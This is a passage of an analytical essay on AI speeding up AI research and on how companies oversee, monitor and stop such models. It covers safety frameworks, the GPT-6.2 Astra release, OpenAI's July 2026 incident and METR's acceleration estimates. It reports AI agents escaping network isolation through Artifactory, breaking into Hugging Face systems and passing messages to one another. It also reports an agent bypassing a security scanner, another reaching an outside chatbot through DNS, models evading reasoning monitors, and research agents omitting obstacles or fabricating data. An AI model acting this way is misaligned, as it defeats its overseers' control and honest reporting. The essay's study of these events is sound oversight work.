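Together, these studies support using AI to choose what people read, and having people search the code before they see the AI's comments. None of them tested that order, but it should reduce the tendency to look only at the code the AI commented on.

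### Judging research by its write-up

Research is harder to check than code because the finished paper leaves out most of the decisions behind it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that run experiments and write papers on their own. When choosing which experiments to report, both favored those that had scored well on the final test, which makes a lucky result look like a real one. Both also sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the supplied data without saying so in the paper.

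Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether a piece of research had such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the code and the logs of the whole process. People might do better or worse than this 2025 model. But even an expert can't discover an omitted experiment from a paper that doesn't mention it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) notes that an AI reviewer with only the text could not detect entirely fabricated results.

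A summary of the logs may be misleading. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research, advises checking the raw data because models tend to interpret errors as promising signals and rate mediocre results too highly.

AI can do some of this checking where people wouldn't bother. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. Some of the AI reviewers had examined the papers' code, and one scientist commented that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out". But people can also end up doing little of the checking themselves. In another assessment, a scientist confirmed three of the AI reviewers' points by asking Claude Code.

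### Signing off on what others built

Executives often approve products they didn't build. The head of an aircraft maker doesn't inspect a new plane's wiring, but the approval still means something because inspectors outside the design team have tested the plane, records allow an investigator to trace a fault to a particular part, and the company can delay the plane while rivals are still barred from selling uncertified ones.

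AI companies get some independent testing. When Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, for example, it kept one set of attacks hidden from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the check's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But much of the evidence used to approve a model comes from tests that the company's own models helped to write, run and grade.

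Records should be the easiest condition to meet, because software can log everything an agent does. But the logs are useful only if somebody examines them, and they don't replace a person who understands the work. An aircraft executive who has doubts about the wiring can ask the engineer who designed it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* points out that code review has always assumed there is someone who can explain a change and maintain it. When one agent writes the code and another reviews it, there may be no such person to ask.

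The condition most in doubt is that people will have enough time to refuse a release. The experts at CSET's workshop expected automation to leave people with less time for review and fewer results they could easily understand, as competition pushed companies to move fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). OpenAI did pause some of its training for two weeks, which shows that a company can stop, but it did so after a serious security failure. An executive with only a vague doubt about a model that has passed its tests would find it much harder to justify a two-week delay.

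## The decision to release a model

A company can more easily act on a doubt about a model if it has written down in advance what would make it hold the model back. Leading developers do this in their safety frameworks, which set thresholds for the dangerous abilities they test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Lawmakers increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account, although each company writes its own.

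### Who advises and who signs

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff first report on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, then reviews the reports, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation, as OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release, according to a 2025 OpenAI progress report. The company publishes its findings with each release.

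The advisory group therefore can't block a release by itself. The executives who decide also have to worry about revenue and rivals, and the board committee above them relies largely on evidence that the company's staff and models have prepared.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the May 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share that decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now also publishes regular Risk Reports, which cover the danger from its models as a whole.

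Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal governance bodies. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires staff to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels. At all three companies, outsiders can test a model or comment on the evidence, but nobody outside the company has to approve the release.

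### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the company also needs such safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

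A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognize it either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months. The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halting further development at that point until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

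A May 2026 critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the measure based on results would trigger far too late. At five times the normal pace, seven months would bring almost three years of progress before anyone had to stop. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation or "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. These objections seem right for the measure based on results. The other measure could trigger earlier, but somebody at OpenAI would have to decide that an agent had overtaken the company's research scientists.

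The critique proposes that companies halt when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. The horizon was one working week in METR's November data, so models would reach two months after about three more doublings, or in roughly eleven months at the current pace. This threshold would be much easier to check than OpenAI's. But a model can have a long time horizon but weak research judgment, so the rule might stop a company whose models still couldn't run a research program.

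Anthropic used a lower threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Under the 2025 policy, crossing it would have required Anthropic to strengthen its protection against theft of the model and to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which would put the company close to that threshold and well short of OpenAI's. The match is approximate because AI probably accounts for much of the speedup, but not all.

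Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also gives a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of acceleration that would count. For models that reach this level, the company extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use. That makes sense for this risk, because a model can speed up a company's research without any customer using it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that such policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic weakened its commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace of development. The argument has some force, but every competing company can make it.

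OpenAI's framework is also changing. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November OpenAI was still classifying new models by its High and Critical thresholds.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

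OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical ability. Astra was also the first model it released with a High rating for self-improvement, while Sol fell below that level (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

Under OpenAI's rules, these ratings determine how strong the safeguards have to be, but none of them prevents a release. The argument inside the company is therefore about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

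The tests turned up several reasons for caution. Mowshowitz, who went through the system card section by section, quotes OpenAI's own summary of them:

| Finding | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work | Added instructions in Codex that reduce the omissions |
| Both had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests | Changed which high-risk requests the models refuse |
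| Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests | Reported it |
| Astra was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning | Reported it, and kept monitoring actions as well as reasoning |

The first two problems have at least partial remedies, and OpenAI can rerun the tests to see whether the remedies work. The other two are harder because they weaken the evidence for releasing the model. The usual response to a model that recognizes tests is to watch it closely in real use, but that works less well if the model can evade the monitors.

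Mowshowitz sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan for the monitoring problem, and he expects monitoring of the models' reasoning to lose its value where it matters most. But he accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. That is a reasonable basis for releasing this model, though a weaker one for its successor if the trend continues.

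The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz sees this as falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time. A model that misbehaves at the same rate but is better at hacking can do more damage, so a similar score isn't enough to show that the risk hasn't increased.

OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far. For self-improvement, it increased monitoring and ran extra alignment checks, and it tightened internal security to guard against misuse of the models and unauthorized actions by them. It also made it harder for rivals to train copies on the models' answers. Mowshowitz credits the company for openly rating Astra High, but doubts that the added measures would be enough if they were needed.

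A company can also limit who gets a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI runs two programs that give greater access to people it has vetted, Daybreak for defenders of computer systems and Rosalind for life scientists. A company can therefore make separate release decisions for different groups of users, and loosen or tighten each group's access later.

### A model at work before its release

OpenAI used the GPT-6.2 models internally before releasing them. In the system card, it calls Astra the first model rated High for self-improvement that it is deploying "externally", which leaves open whether an earlier internal model had reached the same level. When a model speeds up AI research, the date researchers start using it matters more than the release date. From then on it can write code and training data for its successor, and that work stays in the successor even if executives later refuse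 to release the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 release, describes three stages in a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the document.

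Several decisions come before the public one:

| Decision | What it makes possible | Who decides at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | The model learns by trying tasks, often with tools | People at the company; it wants written safety documentation to become a requirement |
| Scale the run up | The model may gain abilities that smaller runs didn't show | People at the company, after smaller runs and tests |
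| Give a model access to research systems | The model can run code on the training cluster | Staff, who reviewed each kind of work separately after the July 2026 incident |
| Use the model internally | The model can reach the internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Staff carry out a safety review, which the advisory group may check |
| Release the model | Customers can use it | Top management, on the advisory group's recommendation |

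The earlier a decision comes in a model's development, the less formal its procedure tends to be. OpenAI has acknowledged this gap at the first step. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company hopes this documentation will eventually resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that standard "aspirational" because each new level of ability brings surprises.

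OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage. During research, it doesn't yet trust alignment training to prevent harm, so it mainly isolates and monitors the model. Models at this stage haven't finished safety training, they take huge numbers of actions that no person sees, and researchers sometimes use them on an unusual scale. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics.

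Isolation becomes much less useful once employees use the model for real work, since it then needs access to the company's systems. OpenAI calls this move to internal use a major change in risk. Beforehand, staff test the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier work in Codex. During internal use, OpenAI monitors everything the model does and normally requires employees who use Codex to turn on an automated reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to them.

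Internal use can also expose problems that tests miss. In 2026, OpenAI gave employees a model that could work on open-ended problems for long periods. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the model's work led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, but that the same persistence gave it more chances to do things its users didn't want. In one case, it worked around a security scanner and stated openly that it was doing so. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

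The company paused internal use, turned the incidents into new tests, and built monitoring for whole sequences of actions. By July 22 it had restored limited access. The incidents are a good reason to use a model internally before releasing it, because employees found the problem before customers could. They are also a reason to treat internal use as a serious decision, because it exposed the company's own systems to behavior that its tests had missed.

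### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's most serious failure that summer involved a model that was never going to be considered for release. In early July, the company was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities and had tried to cut them off from the internet. The agents got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

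The agents got out to the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that OpenAI used to fetch software packages. They also wrote files to the service and used it as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model, according to 日本時事新聞.

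OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model. It had concentrated on frontier training runs and models that employees were using, which it considered the highest risks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring rule was based on expected ability, and it failed because the expectation was wrong.

Artifactory became unstable and stopped working on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on July 5. It investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research wrote independent reports. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

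The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI had already broken its own rules. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which would have required safeguards before development could continue. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that this was the plain reading of the framework. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Only the company decides when a model meets the published definition of Critical.

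### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

On July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service that ran programs for training, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only for its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI paused only some of its research. It first stopped work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume. Some work continued under new controls. Astra-class models also kept using chips between July 20 and August 6, mostly for runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

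On August 7, OpenAI imposed a second restriction for a different reason. It announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. From then on, researchers could run Astra only in higher-security environments, and the company had to monitor all of Astra's tool use. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

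Only the August restriction moved computing power to other models. In the following week, Astra-class computing fell by 59.2%, and a 17.2% rise in computing for other models offset about 85% of that cut. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the work OpenAI analyzed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

So OpenAI could restrict its most dangerous model without leaving many chips idle. Researchers could still use the chips to train other models and run other experiments, some of which may help with the next frontier model. The restriction was meant to make Astra safer to work on, not to slow research in general. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power when new controls restrict its use. A company or government that wanted to slow the whole cycle would have to limit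 the chips as well as the model.

By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical, a rating no earlier model had received. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that with suitable tools Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model anyway, with stronger safeguards. The pause changed the conditions for working on Astra and for releasing it, and probably delayed the release, but didn't prevent it.

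### Stopping a loop midway

OpenAI's new monitoring uses small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the staff on call have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which makes it easier to act on a suspicion.

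The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol.

On September 20, an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a flaw in the settings of the DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. It used the flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and blocked this route at two independent layers.

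Detection had improved greatly since July, when nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, but the human response was the slow part. If the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, two and a half hours was much longer than the August rule seems to allow. Some delay is understandable, because investigating an alert takes time and a needless halt wastes expensive computing, but an agent can do a great deal in two and a half hours.

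OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in an experiment. If Control Room fails, the frontier models in research also stop. The company is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, though this would have saved almost no time on September 20, because the delay came before anyone gave the order.

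These episodes are good evidence that people can stop a large research operation partway through and keep parts of it stopped for weeks, at least after a clear security breach. But stopping the agents doesn't remove the code they have merged or the data they have produced.

### Stronger models that stay inside

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

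Employees' fears don't measure risk, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the account fits what OpenAI has published about its own incidents, at least one of which involved an unreleased model.

Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Internal-only use would protect the public from misuse by customers and make it harder for rivals to copy the models. It would do little about the risks of automated research, because the models would still have access to the source code and could still help build their successors. It could also leave outsiders with less information, since companies publish system cards mainly when they release a model.

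OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither company committed to a specific limit on internal use in its response.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Risk Reports can cover models that a release decision does not cover. In its report on the situation as of July 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed that part of the report and published its conclusions on October 20.

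METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, the next one may be safe too if the same methods still work, but safety that depends on a model not being capable enough shrinks with each improvement. At the rate METR measured in November, the time horizon of the best models grows by nearly 80% in three months, roughly the time between the situation Anthropic described and METR's review. Executives would need new evidence to apply the July conclusion to a later model,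 even if nothing had gone wrong in the meantime.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, such as ways around a monitor. But in this case, people with only the public version would have had too favorable a view of the monitoring, which is a strong reason to give reviewers access to confidential material.

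OpenAI has started a pilot in which four outside organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises, with agreed rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing their findings. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

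OpenAI announced the pilot on November 16 and released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day, so these assessments almost certainly came too late to influence the decision to release it.

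## How much each generation speeds up the next

Test results go out of date sooner if each model helps its company finish the next one faster. How much faster depends on how much of the work agents leave at its old speed. Amdahl's law, which limits what faster coding can do for an engineer's week, gives the speedup S of a whole job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that agents speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose 80% of the work becomes ten times faster (p = 0.8, s = 10). That 80% shrinks to 8% of the original time, while the other 20% takes as long as before. The job then takes 28% of its original time, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if agents finished their share instantly, the job would run only five times as fast.

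The last steps that agents take over matter a great deal. If agents made 95% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job would be 6.9 times as fast. The remaining 5% might be a researcher deciding which result to believe, or a training run that takes three weeks whether a person or an agent starts it.

Real research doesn't follow the formula. A team can start other experiments while one is running, or try ideas it would once have skipped because the code took too long to write. A task that took a tenth of the researchers' time may have contributed far more or far less than a tenth of the progress. So task speedups alone can't show how fast AI is advancing, and somebody has to measure the models themselves.

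### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did this work at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. Mowshowitz quotes a list of materials that also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

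METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On that measure, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

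The interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent climb look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

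Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. With internal models included, the faster pace continues after the jump, and the estimate rises to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Outsiders who rely on released models would have missed some of the best evidence of acceleration.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. That figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic without AI would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors also helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

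*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), reports that METR found no shortage of data or computing power holding Anthropic back. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Members of METR's team disagreed with each other on some points. The finding may hold only for tasks that a program or a model can grade. Agents have done worse on research without quick feedback, so progress on the messier work may not have doubled.

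### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Most of the evidence behind these conclusions isn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains in its opening that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

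That is a reasonable motive, because a detailed account of how agents speed up frontier research would help any rival. But the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's word on the most important question, how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Full publication might not have settled that question. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

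In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

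The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The July 2026 version compares the rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and counts a doubling only if AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

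The plausible range for Anthropic's speedup is 1.3x to 3x, so no measurement could have identified the week it passed 2x. A company that waits for proof of a doubling will therefore probably act late.

### OpenAI's pretraining record and Google DeepMind's index

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

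The result is striking because researchers would normally expect a slowdown. Under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of data and computing power than the last. The measure also needs no AI judge or benchmark questions, which avoids some of the doubts about METR's work at Anthropic. But a sevenfold change in how fast the loss falls doesn't mean that research is seven times as fast, or that models are gaining useful abilities at seven times the rate. A single good idea or an unusually large training run could bend the curve. OpenAI places the bigger effect in the future, writing that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

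Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely to mean AI that helps to build its successors.

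The two statements can both be true. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so agents might do a lot of useful work and still only keep progress at its old rate. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the statements. The October report deserves more weight for now because it describes a measurement, while the interview remark doesn't give a rate. Anthropic may also have sped up more than Google DeepMind has, since the companies use different models in different ways.

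### More chips or faster researchers

Computing power complicates all of these comparisons because it has grown while the agents have improved. A company uses it to run preliminary experiments, train the final model, and run the agents. METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but that confidence doesn't extend to the compute used for experiments.

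Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high for this reason. If agents let researchers write experiments several times faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy several times as much computing power to run them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

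With compute fixed, labor would have to increase about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If the company also doubles its research compute, doubling labor is enough, though doubling labor alone would raise the pace by only 46%. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

The argument shows that a doubled pace is consistent with very different amounts of help from AI. Its weak point is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute partly from Anthropic's incentives. It is also unclear how to divide the credit between agents and chips. If Anthropic bought extra chips because agents had made the purchase worthwhile, then without the agents it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. The distinction between agents and chips still matters for forecasting the next few years, because a company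 can copy an agent in seconds but may wait years for a new data center.

The same problem affects the other two companies. OpenAI's compute grew a lot during 2026, which could account for some of the fall in loss, and Google DeepMind named compute as a cause of its one result above the trend. Regular figures on how companies allocate their compute, which Anthropic proposed in September, would help. A better test would give similar teams the same chips and different generations of agents, much as METR's small pilot with two Claude models did for a single task.

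### Asking staff, and timing them

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

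It is unclear what respondents meant by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one interpretation, that Mythos helps the company as much as if every technical employee could work four hours for each real one. That is a much stronger claim than saying they finish a typical coding task in a quarter of the time. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked separately about speed and value, meaning what the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The two can differ widely when people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

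METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of staff surveys in a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It found that a survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed for the purpose, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers.

The best-known example of that difficulty is METR's 2025 randomized trial, which took tasks from 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Self-reports can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds up work or slows it down.

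METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models no longer slow developers down but speed them up materially, though METR can no longer measure by how much with the same method. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it by hand. The tasks left in the trial were the ones AI helps with least, so the trial probably underestimated the gain. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time from start to finish of one task a poor measure of the speedup.

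METR has instead tried to estimate the time savings from records of real work. In January 2026 it collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had a language model guess how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. That February, it reported time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures cover only tasks that people had chosen to give to Claude, and nobody did the same tasks without AI to check the model's guesses.

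### How a doubling could need tenfold labor

If METR is right about the doubling, researchers must be working more than twice as fast, because their labor is only one input to progress. In July 2026, METR published a guess that overall research and development would run twice as fast when researchers were about 3.5 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives the same result with compute fixed.

Cotra arrives at a much larger number in three steps:

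1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for the total to double its pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labor has to rise by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
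3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After some months at the new pace, the labor needed to keep it up may be around 10 times the old amount.

Cotra compares this tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Hiring nine colleagues for every researcher would achieve less, because people in a large team duplicate work and have to coordinate.

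Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to the calculation's answer. The match is only weak support, because researchers could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, as METR's trial suggests, and the calculation would give a far lower answer if Anthropic had expanded its experiments as Tadepalli suspects. The more lasting point is the third step, that if ideas are getting harder to find, agents must keep improving just to hold progress at twice the old pace.

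### When the feedback gains speed

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on a race between better agents and harder problems. A simple model describes the case in which agents do all the research. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let E be all the research effort it has spent so far, both measured relative to a starting point:

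A = E^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Doubling the total effort doubles efficiency if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

For efficiency to double, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But after a doubling, the same chips can also do twice as much research in a month. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time that a doubling takes, compared with the last one:

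2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress continues but slows down.

Limited computing power makes acceleration harder. Suppose labor grows with efficiency but the compute for experiments stays fixed, and the two combine as in Greenblatt's formula. Doubling efficiency then multiplies monthly research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the ratio becomes 2^(1/r − 0.55). The table shows both cases. The third column gives the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

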